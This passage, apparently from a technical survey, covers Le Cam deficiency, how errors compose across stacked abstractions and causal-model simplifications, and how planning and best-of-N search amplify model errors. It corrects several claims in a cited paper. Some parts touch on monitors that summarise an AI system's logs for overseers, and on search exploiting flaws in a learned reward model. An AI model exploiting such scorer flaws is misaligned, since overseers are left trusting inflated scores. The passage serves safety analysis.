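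If the loss is unknown in advance, one can minimise a version of deficiency that averages over a prior instead of taking the worst state. Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that for fixed features and finitely many outcomes, finding the best channel is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Searching for the features at the same time is much harder because the problem is no longer convex.

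Sometimes the question is not known in advance, as when a company trains features on a large collection of pictures and other people use those features for their own purposes. Van Rooyen and Williamson proved that the feature gap is at most ε for every question and every loss between 0 and 1 exactly when some decoder can reconstruct the data from the features with an average error probability of at most ε. The result about perfect reconstruction in the previous section is the case where ε is zero. The condition is necessary because reconstruction is one of the tasks, and sufficient because no other task is harder. Van Rooyen and Williamson present the theorem as a partial explanation of why autoencoders work. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to compress data and then restore it.

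The error probability of the best decoder is at most half the conditional entropy of the data given the features, in bits. This gives a bound on the loss without a square root. For a fair bit and a reading that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.0057, compared with 0.063 from Pinsker's inequality and a true loss of 0.001. But the bound grows with all the information missing from the features, whether or not it matters to the decision. For example, any decision about a coin's bias can be made just as well from the number of heads in ten flips as from the full sequence. If every bias is equally likely, knowing that number still leaves about 5 bits of uncertainty about the sequence, so the bound is 2.5, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

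Exact reconstruction is also too strict for continuous data. If a summary rounds temperatures to the nearest degree, almost no temperature can be recovered exactly, although the average error is only a quarter of a degree. A second theorem assumes instead that similar actions work well for similar data. If acting on one data point when another is correct loses at most λ times the distance between them, the feature gap is at most λ times the average reconstruction distance. If λ is 0.01 per degree, rounding loses at most 0.0025. This assumption probably suits heating a room, but not a system in which a tiny change in the input flips the correct decision.

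### "Le Cam Distortion"

*Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) applies deficiency to a common engineering problem, where a model trained on good data has to work on worse data, such as blurred photographs. Many existing methods train the model to represent good and bad data in the same way. Akdemir argues that this forces the model to discard whatever information the bad data lack, and instead proposes learning a channel that degrades the good data, then training on the result. Because blurring is a garbling, a channel can in principle turn good data into a perfect imitation of bad data, but the reverse is impossible.

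The main theorem is sound. For losses between 0 and B, a deficiency of ε raises the lowest achievable worst-case loss by at most Bε, which follows directly from the randomisation criterion. According to part (i) of Theorem 3.8, a deficiency of ε also preserves log-likelihoods to within a multiple of ε. But its proof sketch applies the main theorem to the log loss, which the theorem doesn't cover because log loss has no upper limit.

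The noisy bit is a counterexample to the claim itself. The clean bit takes the wrong value with probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any channel from the noisy reading to a fake bit produces a wrong value with positive probability in at least one state. The expected difference in log-likelihood is therefore infinite for every p above zero, even though the deficiency is only p.

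The paper's appendix also argues for the claim from a "Hinge Theorem" about log-likelihood ratios, but the same example refutes that theorem as stated. The theorem would still be false if zero probabilities were ruled out. For example, an instrument that errs once in a thousand readings has a deficiency of about 0.001 relative to one that errs once in a million. A reading from the first shifts the log-likelihood ratio by 6.9 nats in one direction or the other, and a reading from the second shifts it by 13.8, so the two ratios differ by at least 6.9 whatever channel connects them.

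Two other statements in the paper need correcting. Its theorem on sufficiency swaps the two directions of deficiency and, read literally, would make every summary sufficient. The paper also gives a lower bound of 8.49 for the deficiency of some noisy Gaussian data relative to clean data, but no deficiency can exceed 1. Passing on the noisy data unchanged shows that this one is at most about 0.65. Neither error affects the main theorem.

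The experiments compare training on good data only, matching the representations of good and bad data, and simulating the damage. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In the control tasks, an agent tries to hold a point at zero using noisy sensors. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

| Test | Good data only | Matching | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
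| Photographs, accuracy on clean images | 81.0% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| Photographs, accuracy on degraded images | 17.5% | 34.7% | 26.5% |
| One-dimensional control, return with noise | −48.6 | −1290.2 | −25.3 |
| Two-dimensional control, return with noise | −166.9 | −1789.4 | −61.7 |
| Gaussian data, squared error when clean | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| Gaussian data, squared error when noisy | 12.17 | 1.94 | 5.17 |
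| Hopper, return with degraded data | 959 | 157 | 37 |

Higher is better for accuracy and returns, and lower is better for squared error. The results on photographs and the two control tasks support Akdemir's argument that matching can destroy useful information. Simulation did not hurt performance on clean photographs, though matching did better on degraded ones. Akdemir attributes that gap partly to compression and downsampling that the simulator left out, but the description of the test images mentions only blur and noise.

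The Gaussian test supports the opposite conclusion. Matching did much better on the noisy data and only slightly worse on the clean data. The simulator learned a noise level of 1.67, when the true level was about 5. On Hopper, training on good data alone beat both alternatives by a wide margin, which Akdemir attributes to having to learn a simulator from limited experience.

A further test used synthetic data on human immune-system genes to measure how well simulation recovered detailed gene variants from coarse records. Simulation got 90.2 per cent of the variants right, compared with 90.8 per cent for a standard statistical method. It was slightly better at estimating how common each combination of variants was, with a correlation of 0.999 against 0.986. The researcher knew exactly how the records had lost detail, so the simulator didn't have to learn it.

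The experiments don't test the theorem's guarantee, because they measure maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rather than deficiency. MMD compares the averages of a chosen family of smooth functions under two distributions, and it can miss large differences. In one of Akdemir's checks, two distributions had the same mean and variance, but one had a single peak and the other had two. The total variation distance between them was about 0.40, yet their MMD was close to zero. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a decision based on the wrong distribution could therefore be off by about 0.40 in expected payoff despite the near-zero MMD.

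A better estimate of total variation would not fully solve the problem, because the method matches unlabelled data. Deficiency requires a good imitation in each state, which here means each class of picture. If cats and dogs were equally common, a simulator that turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat would reproduce the overall mix of pictures perfectly, yet its total variation would be 1 for both classes. Akdemir's simulators cannot swap classes this way because they can only add blur and noise, but a flexible neural network could.

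## How do errors add up when abstractions are stacked?

People often build one abstraction on top of another. For example, a monitoring program might reduce an AI system's activity log to scores, a second program might turn the scores into a report, and a manager might read only the first page. Each step loses a little information, and whether the total loss stays small depends partly on how one measures it.

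### Deficiency

Let X₀ be the full data, X₁ a summary of the data, and X₂ a summary of X₁. Suppose someone can simulate X₀ from X₁ with an error of at most ε₁ in every state of the world, and X₁ from X₂ with an error of at most ε₂. They can then simulate X₀ from X₂ with an error of at most ε₁ + ε₂. *A complement to Le Cam's theorem* (2007) gives this triangle inequality for any three experiments E, F and G:

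δ(E, G) ≤ δ(E, F) + δ(F, G),

where δ(E, G) is the deficiency of E relative to G, the error in imitating G from E.

The proof uses the fact that a channel never increases total variation. For each input x, the channel gives any output event some probability f(x) between 0 and 1, and the event's overall probability is the average of f over the input distribution. The averages of f under two input distributions differ by at most the total variation between them, so the probability of any output event also differs by at most that amount.

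Van Rooyen and Williamson complete the proof by chaining the two simulations. Let K be the channel that turns X₂ into fake X₁, and L the channel that turns X₁ into fake X₀. The output of K differs from real X₁ by at most ε₂, so using it in place of real X₁ changes the output of L by at most ε₂. Given real X₁, L's output is within ε₁ of real X₀. The total error is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂, and because K and L don't depend on the state, the bound holds in every state at once.

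Repeating the argument shows that n layers, each with a deficiency of ε relative to the layer before it, have a total deficiency of at most nε. By Le Cam's randomisation criterion, seeing only the last layer adds at most nε to a person's expected loss in any decision with losses between 0 and 1.

Deficiency is not symmetric, as Abraham and Nickl note, so all the deficiencies must point in the same direction. The data can always simulate a summary perfectly, so the deficiency in that direction is zero however bad the summary is.

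### Noisy copies

The noisy bit from earlier sections shows how tight the bound is. Start with a bit and copy it n times in a row, each time from the previous copy. Each copying step flips the bit with probability p. The final copy is wrong if the number of flips is odd, which has probability

(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

This is also the deficiency of the final copy relative to the original bit. With p = 0.01, the deficiency is 0.091 after 10 layers, close to the bound of 0.10. After 100 layers it is 0.43 while the bound is 1, so the bound is useful only for short chains.

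The gap arises because np counts how often each layer miscopies the layer before it, and in a long chain many flips correct a bit that is already wrong. Measured against the original bit, layer k adds an error of only p(1 − 2p)ᵏ⁻¹, which is 0.01 for the first layer and 0.0014 for the hundredth. These hundred errors add up exactly to the chain's total error of 0.43, so the triangle inequality introduces no slack in this example.

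Van Rooyen and Williamson bound the total loss from stacked learned features in two ways. The first bound adds up what each layer loses about the state. The second replaces each term with the error in reconstructing the previous layer, which covers every possible question but can be much larger. For example, the number of heads in ten coin flips keeps all the information the flips give about the coin's bias, but if every bias is equally likely, the best guess at the sequence from that number is wrong 79 per cent of the time. With the reconstruction bound, engineers can train one layer at a time without knowing the eventual question, and stop before a layer that loses too much.

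### When later layers dampen earlier errors

Suppose an early error changes a later layer's input distribution by d in total variation. The original and changed distributions share 1 − d of their probability, and the layer treats that part identically, so only the remaining d can make the outputs differ. If any two inputs to the layer give output distributions at most η apart in total variation, the difference after the layer is at most ηd.

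If every layer multiplies the existing error by a factor η below 1 and adds a new error of ε, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − η), however many layers there are. A layer that flips a bit with probability 0.01 has an η of 0.98, so 100 such layers shrink an early error of 0.1 to at most 0.013. If each of these layers also adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total is 0.5, which is also the limit of the error in the chain of copies.

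This helps little, because the noise shrinks the difference between a true 0 and a true 1 by the same factor. After 100 layers, it has removed 87 per cent of both the early error and the signal. By contrast, a layer with no randomness keeps an error in full if it keeps the affected cases distinct, and removes the error completely if it merges them. For example, rounding temperatures to the nearest degree removes most errors of a hundredth of a degree.

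Errors add up in full when each layer fails on different cases. Suppose a system has one of 100 equally likely faults, and a report of it passes along a chain of 100 people, each of whom leaves out a different type of fault. A reader after the tenth person would miss 10 per cent of faults, and a reader after the hundredth would miss them all. If each person instead lost one report in a hundred at random, the reader at the end of the chain would miss 63 per cent.

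Repetition can slow the growth of error. If each layer makes three noisy copies of the bit, with independent errors, and passes on the majority value, its error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0003. The error rate after 100 layers is then 0.029 instead of 0.43. But this doesn't help if the three copies tend to be wrong at the same time.

### Add information losses before converting them

Mutual information is simpler to add. Let S be the state of the world, and suppose someone computes each layer only from the layer before it. The information that layer k loses about the state is then

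I(S; Xₖ₋₁) − I(S; Xₖ) = I(S; Xₖ₋₁ | Xₖ).

When we sum the left-hand side over all layers, everything cancels except I(S; X₀) − I(S; Xₙ), the total loss, so the layer losses add exactly. In the chain of copies with p = 0.01 and a fair bit, the first layer loses 0.081 bits, the tenth loses 0.028, and all ten together lose 0.441.

If a layer depends on more than the previous one, the terms on the right-hand side can add up to more than the true loss. For example, someone who writes a report from the scores but can also look at the raw data may recover something that the scores omitted.

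The bound √(ε/2) from the previous section converts a loss of ε nats into a limit on the loss in a decision. With several layers, it matters whether we add the losses first or convert them first. Suppose each of 100 layers loses 0.0002 nats.

- **Adding first:** the total loss of information is 0.02 nats, and √(0.02/2) = 0.1.
- **Converting first:** each layer contributes √(0.0002/2) = 0.01, and 100 layers contribute 1.

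If losses in the decision range from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 gives no information. For n equal layers, converting first makes the bound √n times as large.

Suppose 100 independent instruments each read a fair bit correctly 51 per cent of the time, so that each reading provides 0.0002 nats of information about the bit. Each layer of summary drops one reading until none are left. An agent with all 100 readings guesses the bit correctly about 58 per cent of the time, and an agent with none does so half the time. The true loss is therefore about 0.08, which is close to the bound of 0.1.

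### KL divergence between successive models does not chain

Besides summarising data repeatedly, people can stack abstractions by simplifying a model repeatedly and comparing each new model with the one before it. They often use KL divergence for the comparison because it measures the extra log loss from using one model to predict data that come from the other. But the divergence between the first and last models can be enormous even when the divergence at every step is small.

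Consider three coins with heads probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Call their distributions P, Q and R.

| Comparison | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| P from Q | 0.036 | 0.0099 |
| Q from R | 0.099 | 0.0001 |
| P from R | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The divergence of P from R is more than 70 times the sum of the divergences of P from Q and Q from R. Heads is so unlikely under R that the log loss is 1,000 nats when it occurs. Coin Q lands heads once in 10,000 flips, so heads adds only about 0.1 nats to the divergence of Q from R. Coin P lands heads 100 times as often, which raises the contribution to about 10 nats in the divergence of P from R.

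A short calculation shows what is missing from the sum. Let f be the log-ratio ln(Q/R) for each outcome. Then

D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R) + (average of f under P − average of f under Q).

The term in brackets is at most the range of f times the total variation between P and Q. For the coins, this is about 991 × 0.0099, or 9.8, which is the whole discrepancy. The term is much smaller if successive models assign similar probabilities to every outcome. If the probabilities under Q and R are always within a factor of two of each other, the range of f is at most 1.39. One practical remedy is therefore to avoid models that assign probabilities extremely close to zero.

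Without such a restriction, no general bound exists. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) proves that the errors of both steps can be smaller than any chosen ε while the overall error exceeds any chosen number, even with finitely many outcomes. An example is three coins with heads probabilities a, a² and exp(−1/a^1.5), which are the three values above when a = 0.01. As a shrinks, the errors of both steps go to zero, but the overall error grows like 1/√a. When a = 0.0001, the step errors are 0.0008 and 0.01, and the overall error is 100.

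Whether this matters depends on the decision. For payoffs between 0 and 1, replacing the first coin's distribution with the last changes the expected payoff of any action by at most 0.01, the total variation distance between the two. But someone who uses the last model to compress a record of the first coin's flips would need over 1,400 bits to encode each heads.

KL divergence does add up, however, in the common case where people replace the parts of a process instead of repeatedly simplifying one model. Suppose a real process has two stages, and a simulator imitates the first to within ε₁ nats and the second to within ε₂ nats for every input. The divergence of the real output from the simulated output is then at most ε₁ + ε₂. This follows from the chain rule, which splits the divergence for both stages together into the divergence of the first stage and the average divergence of the second.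 Both are averages over the real process, so no intermediate model distorts them.

*Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) distinguishes this "sequential" inequality from the ordinary triangle inequality between three distributions. KL divergence satisfies only the sequential one. If a process has 100 stages and the simulator imitates each to within 0.0002 nats, its final output is within 0.02 nats of the true output, and therefore within 0.1 in total variation. Simplifying the same model 100 times, with an error of 0.0002 nats at each step, does not guarantee either bound.

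### Approximate causal abstraction

Many of the models that people simplify are causal. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and of background conditions that the model doesn't explain. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values.

Let L(u, i) be the state of a detailed model under background conditions u and intervention i, and let H be a simpler model of the same system. To compare them, Beckers and colleagues use a function τ that summarises detailed states and a function ω that translates interventions. The simple model is an exact abstraction if, for every permitted i and every u,

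τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, ω(i)),

where u′ is the simple model's version of the background conditions. An approximate abstraction lets the two sides differ by up to α, for the best way of matching u to u′.

Some detailed interventions have no translation. In the El Niño example, changing the wind at a single location only partly fixes the overall wind variable, so ω isn't defined for that change. An abstraction can be exact for every intervention it covers and still give no guarantee about many other possible interventions.

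Beckers and colleagues studied combining an exact abstraction with an approximation that has error α. If the exact abstraction comes first, the final error is at most α, because α and the final error are both measured on the same simple variables. If the approximation comes first, the final error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction's map, τ, magnifies differences between the two detailed models.

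Suppose a building has 100 heaters, and an approximate model gets the power of each one right to within 0.01 kilowatts. If τ computes the average power, the average is also right to within 0.01 kilowatts, and k is at most 1. If τ computes the total, the error can be 1 kilowatt, so k can be 100. If τ outputs only whether the total exceeds a safety limit, an arbitrarily small error can change a "no" to a "yes", so no value of k covers every case.

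For probabilistic models, they also define a measure that counts only serious errors, which is the chance that two models' predictions differ by at least β for the worst intervention. In a chain of models with the same variables, both the amounts and the chances add up across the steps. If each of ten steps shifts a prediction by 0.1 degrees or more at most 1 per cent of the time, the chain shifts it by 1 degree or more at most 10 per cent of the time.

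We can't always divide a total error into approximation and abstraction. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, three switches A, B and C all stay at 0 unless someone sets A or B. A simple model tracks only whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and predicts that neither ever happens. This prediction is wrong when someone sets B to 1. To make the simple model exact, we would have to alter the detailed model so that setting B changes A to match, and setting A changes B to match. This creates a causal loop, which these models don't allow. However, Beckers and colleagues proved that a suitable altered model always exists if every simple variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables.

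### Two air conditioners

Rischel and Weichwald show that KL divergence fails in a causal model of a room with two air conditioners. The setting of each unit and the temperature of the room all range from 1 to 100. The probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n² if both units are set to 100, to 1/n³ if only the first is, and to 1/100ⁿ if the first is not set to 100.

They simplify this model twice. The middle model ignores the second unit and averages over its settings, and the simplest model ignores both units. They then compare the models' predictions with both units set to 100. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. The divergence of the full model from the simplest one is 1.52 nats, about 2.5 times the sum of those two errors.

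In this situation, the full model gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above 1, the middle model gives 17 per cent, and the simplest gives 1.2 per cent. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01 per cent for the last figure, but their formulas give 1.2.) A developer who validated the middle model carefully and then checked the simplest model only against the middle one would misjudge the simplest model's accuracy.

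They solve this by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information that the outcome provides about the flip, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. By this measure, the two simplifications have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole has an error of 0.37, which is less than their sum. The table also gives two other measures for the same predictions.

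| Measure | Full to middle | Middle to simplest | Full to simplest |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Difference in average temperature | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

KL divergence is the only one of the four measures for which the total error exceeds the sum of the errors at each step. Total variation would therefore also have fixed the example, and it relates more directly to decisions. A Jensen–Shannon distance of d guarantees only that total variation is at most √2 × d, so the composed bound of 0.42 limits a change in expected payoff to 0.59, although the true limit is 0.38.

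### What makes an error composable

Rischel and Weichwald identify two properties that a measure needs for errors to add up in this way. It must obey the triangle inequality, or at least something similar, and further processing must not increase it. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance have both properties, but KL divergence has only the second.

Distances based on the values of variables, like those Beckers and colleagues use, can lack the second property. Two outcomes might be 1 unit apart on one scale and 2 units apart on the next, so relabelling alone doubles the error. Rischel and Weichwald point out that such distances do compose if every map in the chain is "short", meaning that it never increases distances (k is at most 1).

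The Jensen–Shannon divergence itself, without the square root, obeys a weaker version of the triangle inequality in which the square roots add. Ten steps with a divergence of 0.001 each could therefore add up to 0.1, instead of the 0.01 that simple addition would give. This bound is much worse but still usable.

They also object that value-based distances require the modeller to decide how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether the variable is any good. They argue that someone who already knows the task can just test the model on it. This is a fair point, but information-based measures treat a prediction that is wrong by one degree the same as one that is wrong by fifty, so a value-based distance seems more useful for a known danger like overheating.

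### Composing causal abstractions

Their full definition covers models that use different variables. A transformation from a detailed model to a simple one has three parts. The first assigns each detailed variable to a simple variable. The second computes the simple variables' values from the detailed ones. The third is a channel that turns each intervention on the simple model into an intervention on the detailed model, possibly at random.

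This channel specifies how someone would carry out an intervention. For example, total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, and different diets can change their mix in different ways. A model with a single variable for total cholesterol may predict the results well if doctors only use a few similar diets, but it may have a large error if any diet is allowed.

The error of a transformation is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between two predictions, over all interventions on the simple variables. The first is the simple model's own prediction, and the second is found by translating the intervention into a detailed one, running the detailed model, and summarising the result. Rischel and Weichwald proved that if one transformation has an error of e₁ and the next an error of e₂, the combined transformation has an error of at most e₁ + e₂. The proof is like the one for deficiency.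 Replacing the middle model with the detailed one introduces an error of at most e₁, and the processing around it cannot increase that error. The second transformation contributes at most e₂, so the total is at most e₁ + e₂ by the triangle inequality.

This result also lets developers reuse experiments. Suppose player A chooses an intervention and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or simulate it with a model. Player B sees the measurements and states a probability that they are real. B's score is 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability B gave to the correct answer, so B scores 0 by always saying 50 per cent. B's best possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and reality, in bits.

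If the best score against a reference model is s, and a simplification of that model has an error of e in the same units, then the best score against the simplified model is at most (√s + e)². For example, a score of 0.01 and an error of 0.1 give a bound of 0.04. Developers can therefore bound the error of the simplified model without running new experiments in the real world. The bound assumes that they measure and intervene on the simple variables through the reference model's own procedures. For instance, experiments that changed cholesterol through diet give no bound for a drug that changes it.

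### Consistent but empty

A causal abstraction can have a small error and still be uninformative. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) point out that merging all variables into one with a single possible value gives an error of zero, because the simple model always predicts that value and the summary of the detailed model always matches it. A search for the abstraction with the smallest error may therefore return an uninformative one.

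One proposal is to penalise lost information separately from abstraction error. In its example, a detailed model links environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer, and a simpler model leaves out stress. The simpler model predicts the effect of smoking on cancer perfectly, so its abstraction error is zero. The lost information is measured by rebuilding the detailed distribution from the simple one, with probability spread evenly over the missing details. The rebuilt distribution is at a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.44 from the original. For comparison, the abstraction error would be only 0.077 if the simpler model put the risk of cancer at 20 per cent for non-smokers and 70 per cent for smokers, when the true figures were 12 and 62 per cent.

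A chain of abstractions can have a total error of zero in this sense and still discard everything an overseer needs. Deficiency would be above zero in that case, because nobody can simulate informative data from a constant. A safety argument about a stack of causal models therefore needs two bounds, one on the error in the simple model's predictions and one on how much its variables leave out.

The same abstraction error has had at least one practical use. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) learned maps between models of electric-vehicle battery manufacturing so that laboratories in France and the UK could combine their scarce data. Several predictions depend on the same map, so improving it for one intervention can worsen the predictions for another. They therefore trained all the maps together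 instead of fixing each in turn.

### Checking each mechanism separately

Most definitions of causal abstraction compare only the overall effects of interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) introduces a stricter definition that applies to each mechanism, the part of a model that determines one variable from its direct causes. Each mechanism in the simple model must match some combination of mechanisms in the detailed model once we summarise that combination's inputs and outputs. Lorenz and Tull prove that a standard abstraction, in which each simple variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, meets this requirement exactly when the grouping satisfies a condition on the graph of causes.

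Lorenz and Tull's broader aim is to bring several competing definitions of abstraction into one framework. They treat an abstraction as a consistent translation of queries between a simple model and a detailed one. Earlier researchers usually started with a particular intervention on the detailed model and looked for the corresponding intervention on the simple one. Lorenz and Tull argue that it is more fundamental to start with a query about the simple model, such as "what happens if somebody sets the wind variable?", and find the matching query about the detailed one, "what happens if somebody sets all the wind speeds?" They show that most existing definitions fit this pattern, and they extend it to quantum circuits.

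All of their conditions are exact. They describe approximate versions as important for machine learning but leave them to future work, and cite Rischel and Weichwald on how error bounds combine. The argument used for deficiency already gives a bound for a simple chain of mechanisms. If each of n mechanisms matches its detailed counterpart to within ε in total variation for every input, the chain matches to within nε. Checking mechanisms separately would also show which one causes most of the error, whereas a single error figure for the whole model would not.

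## What happens when an agent plans and optimises through an abstraction?

An agent that plans uses its model of the world repeatedly, to predict where each action in a plan leads and to compare many plans before acting. A small error in the model can grow over the steps of a plan. Comparing plans can also amplify the error, because the plan with the highest predicted value may be the one whose value is most overestimated.

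### Growth over time

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a model predicts them all correctly, but its prediction of the next state is off by up to ε in total variation in every situation. How large can the error be in its estimate of the total reward from a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions?

Errors add up over steps as they do over stacked layers, so after t steps the predicted distribution of states is off by at most tε. The expected reward at step t is then off by at most tε as well. Since that reward counts γᵗ towards the total, the total is off by at most

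Σ γᵗ tε = γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 9.9 out of a possible 100. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, call this result the simulation lemma.

The derivation is a little wasteful because tε can exceed 1, which no total variation can. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the real and predicted distributions overlap instead. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. This gives a bound of

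1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

They also show that the bound cannot be improved. If a machine earns 1 per step forever, but the model assumes it breaks down permanently with probability ε at each step, the model's error equals the bound exactly. The table uses ε = 0.001.

| Discount γ | Largest possible total | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
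| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

An agent that uses the model to choose its policy can lose up to twice as much, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks. Suppose the agent must choose between two machines, and the model gives both a breakdown probability of 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.99, each has an estimated value of 91. In reality, the first machine never breaks down and is worth 100, while the second breaks down with probability 0.002 per step and is worth 83.5. An agent that picks the second machine loses 16.5, close to the limit of 18.0.

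Without discounting, the same sum over a plan of H steps is H(H − 1)ε/2, so doubling the length of a long plan roughly quadruples the possible error. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 4.95 over 100 steps and 19.9 over 200. This bound also appears in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### When the errors fade

The broken machine is the worst case because it is never repaired. In many other systems, the effects of early errors fade. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures error by how far, on average, the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If each step adds an error of Δ and multiplies existing distances by at most K, the error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). Take a room model that is off by 0.1 degrees per step. With K = 0.8, its error never exceeds 0.5 degrees. With K = 1, it can reach 10 degrees after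 100 steps, and with K = 1.1 the bound is over 13,000 degrees, which is too large to be useful.

A prediction error also matters less if the confused states offer similar future reward. Zhu and colleagues multiply the total variation at each step by the span of the value function, which is the difference between the highest and lowest future reward that the model predicts across states. The discounted version is γε × span/(1 − γ). If future reward differs by at most 5 between states, the bound in the running example falls from 9.9 to about 0.5. Their bound also includes only errors at states that the policy visits in the real world, so a driving model's errors on ice don't affect the bound in a country without ice.

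A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether decisions based on it are sound. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions that are nearly tied. A model can also have a total variation error of 1 and still value every policy correctly, for instance if it always predicts the wrong one of two states with identical futures.

### Merging similar states

When an agent plans with groups of states, the bound quoted earlier from Abel and colleagues, 2ε/(1−γ)², applies if the states in a group have similar scores for every action. But computing those scores requires solving the original problem first, so it is more practical to merge states with similar rewards and transitions. Their bound for this is much weaker:

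2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of original states and ε limits the difference in reward and in the probability of reaching each group. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.000013.

Part of the problem is that small differences can add up over many groups. If we instead limit the total variation between the group probabilities to δ, the argument for the simulation lemma applies directly, and with equal rewards the agent loses at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². Merging states is then no worse than planning with any other model that has the same error. Even if up to 100 groups are each off by ε, the bound is still informative for ε up to about 0.0005, about forty times higher.

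Abel and colleagues also ran experiments with γ = 0.95, merging states by their scores. In a task with 100 states and random transitions, performance fell gradually as ε rose. In Taxi, where an agent has to deliver passengers, performance stayed at its maximum until ε reached roughly 0.02, then dropped sharply. They explain that once merging states hides information essential for reaching the goal, the agent can earn no reward. At an ε of 0.02, the proved bound allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20, so it was very pessimistic up to that point and did not show how sudden the drop would be.

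Bisimulation metrics measure the similarity of states in a way that accounts for consequences. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use the definition

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γW(P(·|s, a), P(·|s′, a)) }.

R is the reward and P is the distribution of the next state. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula defines d in terms of itself, but we can compute d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. If two states are a distance d apart, the reward an ideal agent can get starting from each differs by at most d.

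Suppose a robot's model always places it one centimetre to the left of its true position. The total variation error is 1, the largest possible. But if the metric assigns a distance of 0.02 to positions a centimetre apart, the model's estimate of the best achievable total discounted reward is off by at most 0.02γ/(1 − γ), or 1.98 out of 100 when γ = 0.99.

Tao and colleagues prove that if every state is within σ of its group's representative, merging changes the best achievable total by at most σ/(1 − γ), half of an earlier bound. In tests on small random problems, the new bound was much closer to the true error. Their bound on the loss from transferring an optimal policy from one world to another is less helpful. In terms of total variation, it is 2γε/(1 − γ)³, or 1,980 in the running example, while doubling the simulation lemma's bound gives 19.8.

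### Search finds the flaws

Suppose an agent draws N plans at random, scores each with its model, and carries out the one with the highest score. One plan in 10,000 has a flaw that the model does not capture, and this error gives the plan a higher score than any unflawed plan. The agent therefore chooses a flawed plan whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

| Plans drawn (N) | Probability of choosing a flawed plan |
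|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 |

Searching can multiply the probability of any flaw by at most N, because the chosen plan is one of the N draws. But N can be huge, since an agent with ten possible actions per step already has 100,000 five-step plans. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of flawed plans that the search could return, and it also gives errors more time to build up.

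Suppose the model gives each flawed plan a score of 1 when its true value is 0, and scores every other plan correctly. Its average error is 0.0001 over all plans, but 0.095 on the plan that the agent chooses from 1,000. Someone who tests the model on random plans will almost always find no errors, even though the model is much less accurate on the plans that the agent picks.

Measuring how far the search moves the agent from its usual behaviour doesn't reveal the danger either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds the KL divergence between outputs chosen from N samples and random outputs at ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats, even though the search has made the flaw about 950 times as likely.

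Ordinary noise causes a milder version of the same effect. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), if N plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). For 1,000 plans that is roughly 3.7σ, even though the chosen plan is no better than the others. Errors that affect all plans equally do no harm, because they leave the ranking unchanged. When errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, searching more plans does find better ones.

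Together, these effects explain why searching harder often helps at first and then hurts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed language models that write N answers and return the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the answers the language model normally gives. The returned answer's shortfall from a good answer has two parts. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second can grow like √N × ε.

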